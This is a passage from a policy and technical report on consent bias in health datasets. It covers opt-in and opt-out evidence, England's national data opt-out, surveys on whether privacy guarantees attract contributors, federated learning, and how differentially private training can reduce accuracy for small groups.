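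The fact that a patient has not opted out is poor evidence that they agree to share their data. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey of 1,279 people across the UK in May 2026, in which 36% did not know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure. A further 27% of all respondents believed they had already opted out, while the official opt-out rate for England was 5.62%. Some of them may have been thinking of a different opt-out, but many are probably still in datasets they think they have left.

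Consent rates also vary greatly with how an institution asks. Across 13 opt-in studies, de Man and colleagues found that 84% of patients agreed, but more than four-fifths of those patients came from three studies in which staff asked in person, by telephone or at the registration desk. When institutions asked by post, 57% agreed. Postal studies that sent reminders averaged 76%, compared with 53% for those that did not. These figures compare different studies, so other differences between the studies may contribute.

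The comparison between broad and specific consent has the same problem. Broad consent had the higher rate (90% against 79%), but eight of the ten specific-consent studies recruited by post, and none of the four broad-consent studies relied on post alone. When the Geneva hospital sought broad consent by post, without reminders, only 23% of patients signed, which suggests that the method of asking explains much of the gap.

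### Who is missing under opt-in

Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that compared patients who agreed to the use of their records with patients who did not. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed. Those who agreed often differed from those who did not, but in no consistent direction. Women were less likely than men to agree in four studies, more likely in two and equally likely in six. All six studies that examined health found a difference, but the patients who agreed were sicker in some and healthier in others. The results for race were somewhat more consistent. White patients agreed more often in three of six studies, two found no difference, and the sixth, from Taiwan, had mixed results.

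The pattern of who consents can change even within one project. In Canada's national stroke registry, patients who agreed were at first younger than those who did not. After the registry changed how it recruited patients, the age difference disappeared but women became less likely to take part. The bias was serious enough that the investigators stopped their follow-up surveys. They later switched to de-identified data under a waiver.

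De Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in tend to be male, better educated, richer and healthier, but the evidence for some of these differences is thin. Only one of the four opt-in studies that compared the sexes found men more likely to agree. Both studies of education found that better-educated people agreed more often, and one of the two studies of income found that richer people did. In the Australian trial, the differences in education and income appeared under opt-in but not under opt-out.

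The largest recent comparison comes from Geneva. The figures below exclude patients whose letters never arrived. They also exclude patients who refused, because hospital policy did not allow the researchers to analyse their data.

| Patients in Geneva | Signed |
|---|---|
| Swiss nationals | 32% |
| Other nationalities | 20% |
| French speakers | 29% |
| Speakers of another language, form available in it | 21% |
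| Speakers of another language, no form in it | 15% |
| Living in the richest communes | 32% |
| Living in the poorest communes | 24% |
| With cancer | 40% |
| With dementia | 20% |

Foreign patients and those from poorer areas were less likely to sign, while patients with cancer or heart disease were more likely to. Kho and colleagues' findings on health may be contradictory because illness can make people more interested in research, but some illnesses also make it harder to read a letter and return a form.

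Severe illness may make patients less likely to consent, the opposite of the effect of moderate illness. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry that de Man and colleagues reviewed, 13% of the women who had not consented had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had. A larger share of Pacific women than of women of European descent had not consented (14.4% against 9.9%), but the share was not larger among Māori women. The registry's data did not distinguish women who had refused from those who had never received a form, so some of this consent bias may have come from busy clinics rather than patients' wishes.

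Even a dataset with the right mix of groups can be biased. Zheng and colleagues studied 2,202 American veterans due for their first prostate biopsy. A waiver let them use all the men's records, so they could compare the men who had agreed in writing to a separate study with those who had not. Black men made up about 60% of both groups, but the biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who had agreed and 69% of those who had not. A model trained only on the men who agreed would probably underestimate the risk for those who did not.

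The separate study involved giving blood and filling in questionnaires, so a request for records alone might have produced less bias. The researchers also report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.41, which implies a much larger difference than the plain percentages do. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their separate results for Black men (0.78) and other men (0.53), so the percentages are safer to rely on.

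Where the law requires opt-in, a hospital can still reduce these losses by asking in person where possible, translating the form into its patients' languages, and sending reminders. There is better evidence that these steps raise consent rates than that they make the dataset more representative, so the hospital should check both.

### England's opt-outs

England has had an opt-out for research since 2014. It began around the time of care.data, a plan for a national database of GP records that NHS England abandoned in 2016 after losing public trust. Patients could stop their records from leaving the GP practice, or stop national NHS bodies from passing them on. By 2016, about 1.5 million people had chosen the GP-level opt-out, according to the campaign group medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026). In 2018 the national data opt-out replaced the opt-out that covered national bodies.

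The next wave of opt-outs came in 2021, when the government announced a new central database of GP records. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs in June, which raised the national rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. The government delayed the plan, but the people who had opted out did not opt back in. The rate was 5.39% in November 2021 and 5.62% in May 2026.

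The national opt-out applies to most research and planning. When more than a million people used it in response to one unpopular plan, they also withdrew their data from most other studies. Many of them may have used the wrong form. medConfidential argues that the GP-level opt-out was the one that mattered for GP records, but GP-level opt-outs rose by only about a quarter, while national opt-outs more than doubled.

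Who opts out has changed over time. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) used hospital outpatient data from 2015–16 and found higher opt-out rates among people in their sixties and seventies than among those in their twenties. The rate was 4.61% among Black patients, 2.87% among white patients and 1.91% among Asian patients. Tazare and colleagues reported that in June 2021 people in their thirties had the highest rate (6.37%), and women opted out more than men (5.53% against 4.41%). They could not update the ethnicity figures because the NHS does not publish opt-out rates by ethnicity.

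Piel and colleagues found slightly fewer opt-outs in the most deprived areas, and by 2021 there was no clear relationship, so poverty did not reduce participation as it often does under opt-in. Rates varied much more from place to place, ranging in 2021 from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. In 2017, 24 GP practices had rates above 50%. Some were so high that Piel and colleagues doubted whether every patient had asked to opt out, and doctors may have made the decision for them.

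Researchers and campaigners disagree about how much harm opt-outs do. medConfidential argues that they have had no material effect, since researchers would have publicised any damage they found. Tazare and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can measure the damage, because the records that would reveal it are missing. They acknowledge that a major research database of GP records was still broadly representative by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation in May 2021. However, the opt-out rate almost doubled soon afterwards, and the finding is little guide to whether people with particular illnesses had left. At an opt-out rate of 5%, the overall effect is probably small for common conditions, but the effect on small groups remains uncertain.

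Recent opt-outs have more to do with who handles the data than with how well it is protected. In August 2026 a health minister told MPs that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months and that he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's data platform. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* that the increase equals about 0.1% of the population. The minister's letter also gives the national rate before the 2021 wave of opt-outs as below 1%, well under the 2.77% the NHS recorded. In the Understanding Patient Data survey, 41% of those who remembered news about Palantir said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out.

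An opt-out also has little value if a project does not honour the type a patient chose. Foresight is a model that predicts the next events in a patient's medical history. Researchers trained it inside NHS England's secure system on de-identified data from about 57 million people, including GP records supplied for pandemic research. According to medConfidential, that GP dataset excluded people with a GP-level opt-out but not those with a national one. Someone who followed the official advice in 2021 could therefore still be in it.

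NHS England paused Foresight in June 2025, after bodies representing GPs said they had not known about this use of their patients' records. The pause shows that de-identification and a secure system did not settle whether the researchers had permission to use the records for this purpose. The dispute has since extended to the model's results. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that the project's own preprint contains no evidence of success, but the group is a party to the dispute, so a board should read the preprint before adopting that view.

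### Opt-outs in Europe and the United States

The European Health Data Space regulation (2025/327) will introduce an opt-out from secondary use across the EU. It lists training and testing algorithms among the permitted uses. Patients can opt out without giving a reason and can change their minds later, but an opt-out does not affect projects that already have a permit. National laws may also let public health bodies use the records of people who opted out, under strict conditions, if those bodies can't get the data another way.

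Under the timetable adopted in 2025, most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, and those for genetic and some other data from March 2031. Countries therefore have time to decide which opt-out figures to publish. If they copy England and omit ethnicity, researchers will not be able to tell which ethnic groups are opting out.

In the United States, opting out often depends on the provider. *Patients: All my best tips on how to opt out of data sharing* (Rosenblat, 2026) describes an investigation by the news organisations CalMatters and The Markup. Rosenblat registered as a patient at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states and tried to find out whether she could refuse to share her data. Some providers made it simple, but others mentioned a right to opt out without explaining how. She calls the process at University Hospitals in Ohio "extremely convoluted".

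Her sample was not random, and she examined data sharing in general, not only research. But the finding matters for consent bias, because if opting out at a hospital takes several phone calls and good English, the patients who manage it will be those with time and confidence. Others who object just as strongly will stay in the data, so a low opt-out rate at that hospital reflects its procedure more than its patients' wishes.

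### How a low overall rate can hide a large loss

Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients, of whom 2,000 belong to a small group B. Everyone else is in group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Opt-out rate | 4.5% | 35% | 5.1% |
| Records left | 93,590 | 1,300 | 94,890 |
| Share of the dataset | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by group size:

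$$r = (1-s)\,r_A + s\,r_B$$

Here s is group B's share of the population, and r_A and r_B are the two groups' opt-out rates. Because s is only 0.02, losing a third of group B barely changes the overall opt-out rate. If group B had opted out at the same rate as group A, the overall rate would have been 4.5% instead of 5.1%.

The formula also implies that r_B cannot exceed r divided by s. At England's overall rate of 5.62%, a group that makes up a tenth of the population could have lost up to 56% of its records, and a group that makes up 5% could be missing altogether.

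The loss is worse if ill people are more likely to opt out. Suppose 100 people in group B have a certain disease and 60 of them opt out. Only 40 of the remaining 1,300 records show the disease, so its rate appears to be 3.1% instead of 5%. A model trained on these records will tend to underestimate the group's risk. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the records for testing, the test will include about eight ill patients from group B. Missing one more of them would raise the measured error rate for ill patients in the group by 12.5 percentage points, so it is very hard to tell whether the model works for them.

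Known ethnic differences in opt-out rates in England are far smaller than in this example. At the rates that Piel and colleagues found, a dataset drawn from equal numbers of Black and white patients would still be 49.5% Black. With the postal opt-in in Geneva, a dataset drawn from equal numbers of Swiss and foreign patients would be only 38% foreign. On this evidence, an opt-out distorts the data much less than a postal opt-in does. Local opt-out rates can still come close to those in the example, so a model trained on data from a few practices or one city needs a separate check.

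### Checking for consent bias when the leavers are unknown

Weighting the remaining records can correct the balance of age or sex, but it can't show whether the patients who opted out were sicker than others of the same age and sex. Tazare and colleagues conclude that researchers probably cannot recover unbiased results from the English data, because nobody has the information needed to justify a correction. An institution can still use totals to find many warning signs of bias.

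A study that seeks consent should begin by counting how many patients were eligible, how many it approached, and how many responded, agreed and refused. Kho and colleagues recommend reporting all of these numbers. If a clinic approached only half of its eligible patients, it should change its routine rather than try to persuade patients. Where the law allows, Kho and colleagues also advise collecting a few key facts about everyone eligible and comparing participants with the rest during recruitment.

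If the institution may not keep that much, it can compare the dataset with its ordinary activity statistics. A hospital usually knows how many patients it treated by age, sex, ethnicity, language and diagnosis. Dividing the number in the dataset by the number treated gives the share of each group that remains. In small groups, subtracting one number from the other can expose individuals. If a hospital treated 12 patients with a rare disease and the dataset contains 11 of them, anyone who can identify the 11 also knows who opted out. The hospital should keep figures for small groups internal or round them before publishing.

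The comparison should include rates of illness as well as demographics. Among the American veterans, a check on cancer rates would have revealed the bias that a check on race would have missed. Disease registries and published statistics can provide the expected rates.

A developer with data from many practices can also test whether the model makes more errors at practices where more people have opted out. This test requires no information about the people who opted out. Practices differ in other ways, so a trend would be a warning sign, not proof that opt-outs caused the errors.

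It also helps to calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. In the example, 700 people from group B are missing, so the group's true rate could be anywhere from 2%, if none of them had the disease, to 37%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the width of the range shows a board how much any estimate depends on assumptions about the missing people.

Finally, patients who opted out of research still come to the hospital, and doctors may use the model on them. Where the rules on quality control permit it, the hospital can count missed diagnoses in each group during routine care. Unlike the other checks, this count includes patients who opted out.

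## Finding out whether stronger protection brings in more contributors

A hospital can raise consent rates by asking patients in person or sending reminders. It is less clear that better protection would raise them, because patients can't see how strong the protection is. They aren't shown the privacy parameter ε, and few would understand it if they were.

Patients can respond only to the protection they believe exists, which can also differ from what an institution announces and what it actually provides. A hospital may train a model under a strict privacy budget and never mention it, while a company may announce safeguards it doesn't apply. Patients may disbelieve a true statement or assume a safeguard that nobody promised.

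### Four guarantees and two kinds of audit

Wang and Dubey (2024), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, surveyed 494 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant imagined that an organisation had asked for their medical record to help develop a treatment for a disease such as cancer or diabetes. The organisation was either a company or a non-profit such as a university. Most participants then read one of four guarantees:

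- Anonymisation, meaning that the technology removes identifying details when it collects the data.
- Access control, meaning that only the scientists working on the treatment can read the data.
- Data expiration, meaning that the data disappear or become inaccessible after a period the donor chooses.
- Purpose restriction, meaning that the organisation can use the data only to develop this treatment.

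Some participants also read that someone would check the technology, either experts appointed by the organisation or anyone who wished to, including the donor. Forty people read no guarantee. Everyone rated how likely they were to donate and said which protections they expected the organisation to provide.

People who read no guarantee expected much more of non-profits than of companies. Between 26% and 37% of them expected a company to provide any given protection or audit, compared with 43% to 76% for a non-profit, excluding audits by donors themselves. Reading about a protection made people more likely to expect it from a company, except for access control. For non-profits, only the expiration guarantee made a significant difference, raising the share who expected deletion from 57% to 100%.

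None of the guarantees had a detectable direct effect on willingness to donate, but people who expected the organisation to use their data only for the stated purpose were much more willing (odds ratio 3.25 for companies and 5.21 for non-profits). If half of the people without this expectation would donate, these ratios imply that about 76% of those with it would donate to companies and 84% to non-profits. People who expected an expert audit were also more willing to donate, but announcing an audit did little to convince people that the protection would work.

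Wang and Dubey infer that guarantees raise expectations, which raise willingness to donate. The survey can't establish that expectations raise willingness, because the researchers randomly assigned the guarantees but not the expectations. Someone who already trusts universities will probably expect them to respect the stated purpose and will also be happy to donate, whatever the guarantee says.

The study's statistical model also held expectations constant when it estimated the effect of a guarantee, so it would miss any effect that works through expectations. The raw percentages don't show such an effect either. Of the 454 people who read a guarantee, 68% were willing to donate. Among those who read none, 89% were willing to donate to a non-profit and about 80% to a company. Mentioning protection may have reminded people of the danger, but only forty people read no guarantee, which is too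 few to support that conclusion.

Small groups are the survey's main weakness. Each combination of organisation, guarantee and audit had between 17 and 22 participants, and a comparison of two groups of 20 can reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. The odds ratio for a company's promise of purpose restriction could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.22 to 1.70, so the promise might reduce willingness steeply or increase it substantially. The survey therefore doesn't show that guarantees fail to increase willingness. Participants also didn't hand over any records, and they were unlike a typical hospital's patients, since 72% had a degree and all of them had signed up to answer researchers' questions.

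Their written explanations suggest a limit to how many contributors any privacy protection could bring in. About half of the reasons they gave for donating or refusing had nothing to do with privacy, such as a parent's illness, a wish to support research or a desire for payment. About one in eight wanted to keep their data to themselves, often for fear of leaks. Another 11% of those asked by a company refused because they disliked companies profiting from health data. One wrote, "They can BUY it from me for a reasonable amount," an objection that a smaller ε would not address.

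### Explaining differential privacy

Differential privacy can involve adding noise during training, which is harder for most people to picture than a hospital deleting a file. For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news organisations and academics, and condensed them into six typical versions. They then asked 1,208 Americans to imagine sharing either their medical records or their salary. Some first read one of the six descriptions, while others read nothing about privacy. None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share.

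In a separate survey of 1,216 people, the same researchers stated the risk of a leak that the participant cared about, without describing the technology. Stating a lower risk made people more willing to share for some kinds of leak. Among people worried about hackers, the odds of sharing were about three times as high when the researchers said there was no risk as when they said the risk was high. Among people worried about third parties or law enforcement, saying there was no risk also helped, but saying the risk was low worked no better than saying it was high.

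Lowering the risk that published charts would expose someone had no detectable effect on people's willingness to contribute data, even among those who cared about that risk. This weakens the case for using differential privacy to attract contributors, because in its usual form it protects only what an institution releases and leaves the original records exposed to hackers and courts. A stricter version, local differential privacy, adds noise on each person's own device before the data leave it. It would address more of these worries but reduce accuracy further.

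*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result. Participants imagined using a health app that asked for seven ordinary facts, such as height, and seven sensitive ones, such as diagnoses and drug use. A description of differential privacy did not increase sharing overall, but it made participants more willing to share the sensitive facts with the app's server.

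The two studies may disagree because Xiong and colleagues tested whether people understood the description of the protection. They showed the description again to anyone who failed a check question, and excluded those who still answered wrongly at the end. Only 59% of answers were right the first time and 75% the second. The positive result therefore applies to people who understood the description, and a hospital can't restrict its invitations to patients who pass a test.

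The content of the description also affected how much people shared. When it focused on definitions, people shared slightly less under the local version than under the weaker standard one. When it explained the practical consequence, whether privacy depended on trusting the company, people shared more under the local version, as one would expect if they had understood it.

An institution could also tell patients how large the remaining risk is. In *To Share or Not to Share*, Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023) converted values of ε into statements of the form "in 1 out of so many cases data misuse can occur" and showed them to 311 people, mostly in the UK, without mentioning differential privacy. The calculation also depended on the dataset's size, because it is harder to pick out one person among millions. The table gives the value of ε at which half of the responses in the medical scenario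 favoured sharing.

| People in the dataset | Highest ε that a majority accepted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 2.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.02 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.93 |

Every threshold is below the ε of about 8 at which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained their chest X-ray model without much added discrimination. But the thresholds should not be read as patients' real limits, because the calculation assumes a worst-case attacker, while a sentence about misuse "in 1 out of so many cases" sounds like a forecast. The wording probably frightened people more than the facts warrant. A hospital that announces a moderate ε this way could lose contributors it would have kept by saying nothing, so it should test the wording first.

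### Which patients respond

Whether stronger protection makes a dataset more diverse depends on which patients agree to share their data because of it. The best evidence comes from *Consumer Views on Privacy Protections and Sharing of Personal Digital Health Information* (Gupta, Iyengar and colleagues, 2023). In July 2020, 3,539 American adults from a nationally representative panel each rated nine scenarios about the use of personal data in diabetes care. The scenarios varied in who used the data, for what purpose, and which of four protections were in place.

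All four protections raised willingness to share on a five-point scale. Asking permission added 0.32 points, a right to have data deleted 0.16, expert oversight 0.13, and letting people see their data 0.08. Together these come to about 0.7 points, more than the 0.4 by which people preferred research to marketing. The effects may look clearer than in Wang and Dubey's survey because each person, unlike a patient opening a consent letter, compared several scenarios and so was more likely to notice the differences between them.

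Some differences between groups work against diversity. Asking permission raised willingness by 0.18 points more among people earning over $100,000 than among those earning under $25,000, and by 0.13 points more among non-Hispanic than Hispanic respondents. Oversight had slightly less effect on Black than on white respondents, but the researchers tested 48 such combinations, and two or three would look significant by chance. Most of the other differences were not significant. On these figures, stronger protection would probably attract somewhat more people from most groups, with a larger increase among the well-off.

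Other surveys measured how willing each group was to contribute, but not how it responds to protection. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* summarises a survey of 13,000 patients at American institutions in the eMERGE genomics network. About two-thirds were willing to join a research database, regardless of the type of consent or how widely the database shared their data. Black patients, poorer and less educated patients, and those with less trust in researchers were more reluctant. The survey's original report, *Public attitudes toward consent and data sharing in biobank research* (2017), adds that 51% would worry about their privacy, while 86% would want to know what would happen if a researcher misused their health information. An invitation should therefore explain what would happen after a misuse, as well as how the institution tries to prevent one.

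Trust also matters when the data would serve patients' own care. *Community Comfort With Automatic Sharing of Race, Ethnicity, and Language Data* found that Black respondents had about half the odds of white respondents of accepting automatic sharing between healthcare providers. People who rarely or never trusted their provider to have their interests at heart had a quarter the odds of people who almost always did.

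Education doesn't consistently predict whether people will share their data. Better-educated people were more willing in the 13,000-patient survey, but people with degrees were less willing to donate data to non-profits in Wang and Dubey's survey. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* describes a randomised trial of consent forms in which more educated participants were less likely to allow public release of their genetic data, as were Hispanic participants. Most participants in that trial were seriously ill and trusted their doctors, so distrust of medicine alone can't explain this reluctance.

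Past discrimination might explain more than ethnicity or income does, but the experiments on guarantees provide little evidence on this. Wang and Dubey report no results by ethnicity or income, and Gupta and colleagues did not analyse experience of discrimination. Some people may make the same choice whatever guarantee they are offered. According to *Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses*, a companion to the July 2020 study, many people had strong views for or against sharing that hardly depended on how the data would be used.

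There is less evidence from real decisions. *Adherence to non-pharmaceutical interventions following COVID-19 vaccination* describes an American study in which participants' data stayed on their phones and differential privacy protected the results. It enrolled 9,318 people, of whom 3,808 contributed to the final analysis. Most participants were white, male and under 40, which shows that strong protection is not enough to produce a representative dataset. The study was open only to people with Android phones and had no comparison group with weaker protection, so it can't show what effect the protection had.

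### Whether hospitals join more readily

Institutions have their own reasons for not contributing data. *Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis of Vertically Partitioned Data Facilitated by PopMedNet* lists concerns about ownership, unapproved uses, patient privacy and the contributing sites' commercial interests. Federated learning addresses some of these concerns by keeping the records at each site.

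Federated learning works in rounds. A coordinator sends the same model to every hospital, and each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the updated parameters. The coordinator averages these, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the result for the next round. A clinic with 1,000 records in a network of 100,000 would typically have a weight of 1%, so recruiting a few small clinics may do little to improve the model for their patients unless the developer changes the weighting.

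*Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* reports that federated models performed about as well as models trained on pooled data, and better than models trained on one centre's data. But the study assumed that the centres shared a goal and already recorded the same variables in the same way. It left aside computer systems, collaboration agreements and staff training, which may well decide whether a hospital can join. Federated learning could also favour rich hospitals, because each site has to run the training itself instead of sending a file.

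For *Systemic Fairness for Sharing Health Data*, Geneviève, Martani and colleagues (2021) interviewed 48 Swiss experts, mostly researchers, who described obstacles that no privacy technology removes. They said that careers depend on publications, so researchers fear that others will use shared data to publish first. They also complained of legal uncertainty that individual researchers are poorly equipped to resolve. Federated learning may ease the fear of losing control over the records, but it doesn't settle who gets credit for the model or whether the hospital may legally use its patients' records for training.

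Willingness to share data seems to be less of a problem than access to it. *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support*, a survey of emergency-care leaders in the UK and Ireland, found that 92.3% supported making data available for research. When asked how much of their data would be accessible, 27.7% said only some, and another 27.7% were unsure or said none. Privacy worries were part of the reason, but leaders who are unsure whether their data can be extracted also need technical help.

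Institutions that share especially sensitive data have looked for legal and organisational assurances as well as technical ones. *Trust, confidentiality, and the acceptability of sharing HIV-related patient data* reports that staff involved in exchanging HIV patients' records said their institutions needed a legal basis, contracts, secure systems and trust in the agency running the exchange. That trust depended partly on whether the agency had shared data before.

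None of these studies compares how many hospitals join a federated project with how many join a pooled one, or checks whether the additional hospitals serve different patients. The claim that federated learning brings in more varied sites is therefore plausible but untested. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* notes that the European Health Data Space is testing a federated model. That test could provide some evidence, but only if its records show which institutions declined to join and why.

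### Does exposure drive minorities away?

Knolle and colleagues fear a cycle in which exposed minorities lose trust, contribute less data and become more exposed as fewer of them appear in it. For this to happen, patients would have to learn that they are exposed, trust medical AI less because of it, and then withhold their data.

Their audit supports the first step of the argument, since several small groups had a disproportionate number of highly exposed records. There is also good evidence that people with less trust are less willing to share their data. The weak step is the claim that exposure reduces trust. Patients can't observe a membership inference attack, and hospitals have no routine way of telling them how exposed they are, so it is hard to see how exposure could reduce their trust before someone tells them about it.

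News of a breach could discourage people from donating data. Some of Wang and Dubey's participants refused to donate because of past leaks, including one who vowed never to share medical data again after a clinician misused theirs. These individual accounts don't show that minorities react more strongly than others. Trust can also fall without a leak, as England's wave of opt-outs in 2021 showed.

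A group may also distrust medical research for reasons that have nothing to do with machine learning. Gupta and colleagues mention historical distrust of biomedical research as one reason for studying racial differences, although they found no overall difference in willingness between Black and white respondents. If such distrust explains a group's reluctance, making the model safer would not be enough to bring its members back.

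The last part of the cycle is uncertain too, because the audit found only a weak to moderate link between a group's size and its exposure. If some members leave, those who remain may become more exposed, but how much depends on how unusual their records are.

To test the cycle, researchers would need to follow the same patients before and after they learn of a risk, and compare them with similar patients who have not heard about it. Studying real incidents would be an easier first step. For example, UK Biobank could compare withdrawals by ethnicity and income after participants' data appeared for sale in April 2026 with those in earlier months. Volunteers for a research project are probably more trusting than most patients, so the effect might be larger elsewhere.

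There is no proof that stronger privacy protection brings in more contributors. A hospital should still reduce the risk to minorities because they could be harmed, even if no more people contribute as a result.

### Guarantees that promise too much

Wang and Dubey warn of "privacy washing", in which an organisation makes vague or exaggerated claims about protection to collect more data. Companies have the most to gain from this because people expect little of them, and a guarantee can raise those expectations. In the survey, announcing an audit added little, so a false guarantee may persuade people about as well as a true one checked by independent experts.

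Hospitals and universities face a different danger, because many people assume that non-profits protect their data well and may feel betrayed when they learn otherwise. Wang and Dubey cite a non-profit mental health helpline that caused a public outcry by sharing data with a company, and earlier research suggesting that people care more about keeping the privacy they expected than about gaining privacy they did not expect. A hospital that loses people's trust may find it hard to regain that trust by offering a better privacy guarantee.

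Common descriptions of differential privacy can mislead without stating anything false. In one of the six that Cummings and colleagues tested, people who join a dataset face "almost no risk". Readers of this version had about 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers could not get their information, which is false under the usual form of differential privacy. People who consent because of this belief may withdraw after the first breach.

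A label could prevent some of this confusion. *Models Matter* (2024) presents one that lists who might see a person's data, with and without the protection. For a hospital using standard differential privacy, the label would show that its own data analysts might see the data with or without the protection. The hospital could add a plain explanation, such as: "We limit what people who use the finished model can learn about you. Our staff can still read your record, and this measure does not protect it if someone breaks into our systems."

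Even the claim that users can learn "very little" would have to rest on an audit of individual patients, because the formal guarantee is weak at ε = 8. The hospital should also make its promise about purpose separately, since differential privacy doesn't stop it from using the records for another project. That promise was the one most closely tied to willingness in Wang and Dubey's survey. A contract, an approval process and penalties for misuse would do more to enforce that promise than extra noise would.

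### Testing willingness before adopting a measure

The most useful test is to vary a real invitation. A hospital that plans to ask for consent can randomly assign patients to different versions of the letter and count how many sign each one. *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research* describes a similar experiment that randomly assigned 1,246 patients to one of four data-sharing forms. All of them had already agreed to take part in the study, so the results are little help in predicting how patients who avoid research altogether would respond. A hospital should therefore randomise the first letter and include everyone who was due to receive it in the results, even those who never reply.

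Three versions of the hospital's letter would answer most of the questions. The first could be the ordinary letter, the second could add a plain account of the technical protection, and the third could instead add a binding limit on what the data may be used for. All three must meet the legal requirements, and every promise must be true. The simplest way to ensure this is to give all participants both protections and vary only how prominently the letter describes them. This test measures the effect of announcing a protection, which is the only way a change in ε could affect most patients' decisions to contribute.

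All versions of the letter should describe the benefit of the research in the same words. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) argues that people need to understand the benefits of contributing as well as the risks. A letter that mentions only risks might put people off for that reason alone.

After patients have decided, the hospital can ask a random sample what they think the protection does and whether they believe it. Asking beforehand would also teach them about the protection, as in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues. It would also help to measure patients' trust in the hospital, much as the Chinese experiment in *Public preferences for health data sharing governance* did for government organisations. If patients understand the letter and still refuse, clearer wording is unlikely to help.

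The test has to be large enough to detect a realistic change. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, the number of patients needed for each version of the letter is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who sign under the two versions. When Geneva's university hospital asked by post, 23% signed. Detecting a rise to 28% would take about 1,200 patients per version. Showing that a letter works better for one group than another takes more. If it raises the rate by five points in one group and not at all in the other, the hospital needs about 2,300 patients per version in each group. For small groups it may have to invite every member, run the test jointly with other hospitals, or accept that it can detect only large effects.

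Before sending the letters, the hospital should decide what result would justify the measure. Suppose it invites 9,000 patients from a large group and 1,000 from a small one.

| | Ordinary letter | Letter describing the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 2,700 sign (30%) | 3,240 sign (36%) |
| Small group | 200 sign (20%) | 220 sign (22%) |
| Small group's share of the dataset | 6.9% | 6.4% |

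The new letter enlarges the dataset by 19% but makes it less balanced. A board that looked only at the overall consent rate would count this as a clear success and miss the imbalance. The small group still gains 20 records, but it takes a separate calculation to tell whether they make up for the noise the protection adds.

The hospital should track withdrawals for a year after the letters come back. If patients who joined because of a guarantee withdraw more often than other patients, they may feel they received less than the letter promised.

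There are usually too few institutions for this kind of experiment, but a coordinator can still learn by varying the order of its offers. It could ask half of the hospitals to pool their records and the other half to join a federated project, then make the other offer to those that decline. Some hospitals will agree simply because they were asked twice, and using both orders lets the coordinator account for that. The coordinator should also record the reason for each refusal and compare the patients of the hospitals that joined with those of the hospitals that did not. If most hospitals that refuse cite a lack of staff, paying for a data engineer may bring in more of them than a stronger privacy guarantee would.

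## Training with differential privacy and checking the result for each group

A hospital that promises patients differential privacy has to apply it during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. A board may accept a small loss of accuracy for everyone in exchange for this protection, but a much larger loss for one small group is harder to justify because its members then receive poorer care.

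### How a private training step works

The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes each step of ordinary training.

1. The program draws a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. It measures the length of each gradient, which reflects how strongly that record would change the model. If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, the program shortens the gradient to C and keeps its direction. This is called clipping.
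3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the size of the batch and updates the model.
4. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, adds the cost of the step to the total ε. The developer chooses the noise and the number of steps so that the total reaches the planned budget at the end.

As a formula, the update for a batch of B records is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

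where g_i is the gradient of record i and σ sets the amount of noise. No record can contribute more than C, so noise proportional to C is enough to mask any one of them.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give a rough formula for the total budget after T steps on a dataset of N individuals:

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{B\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N}$$

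With the same batch size, number of steps and noise, training on a dataset four times as large gives a quarter of the ε. Large hospitals can therefore achieve strong protection more easily than small ones. Training for four times as many steps doubles ε, so a developer can't simply train for longer to make up for the noise.

The method also takes more computing time. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues needed about ten times as long to train their chest X-ray model privately. They also had to replace batch normalisation, a common component, because it mixes information from different patients' images before the program can clip each image's contribution separately.

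### Why small or unusual groups can lose more

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, studied the problem using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. A model trained without differential privacy recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. A model trained with differential privacy, at an ε of about 6, recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

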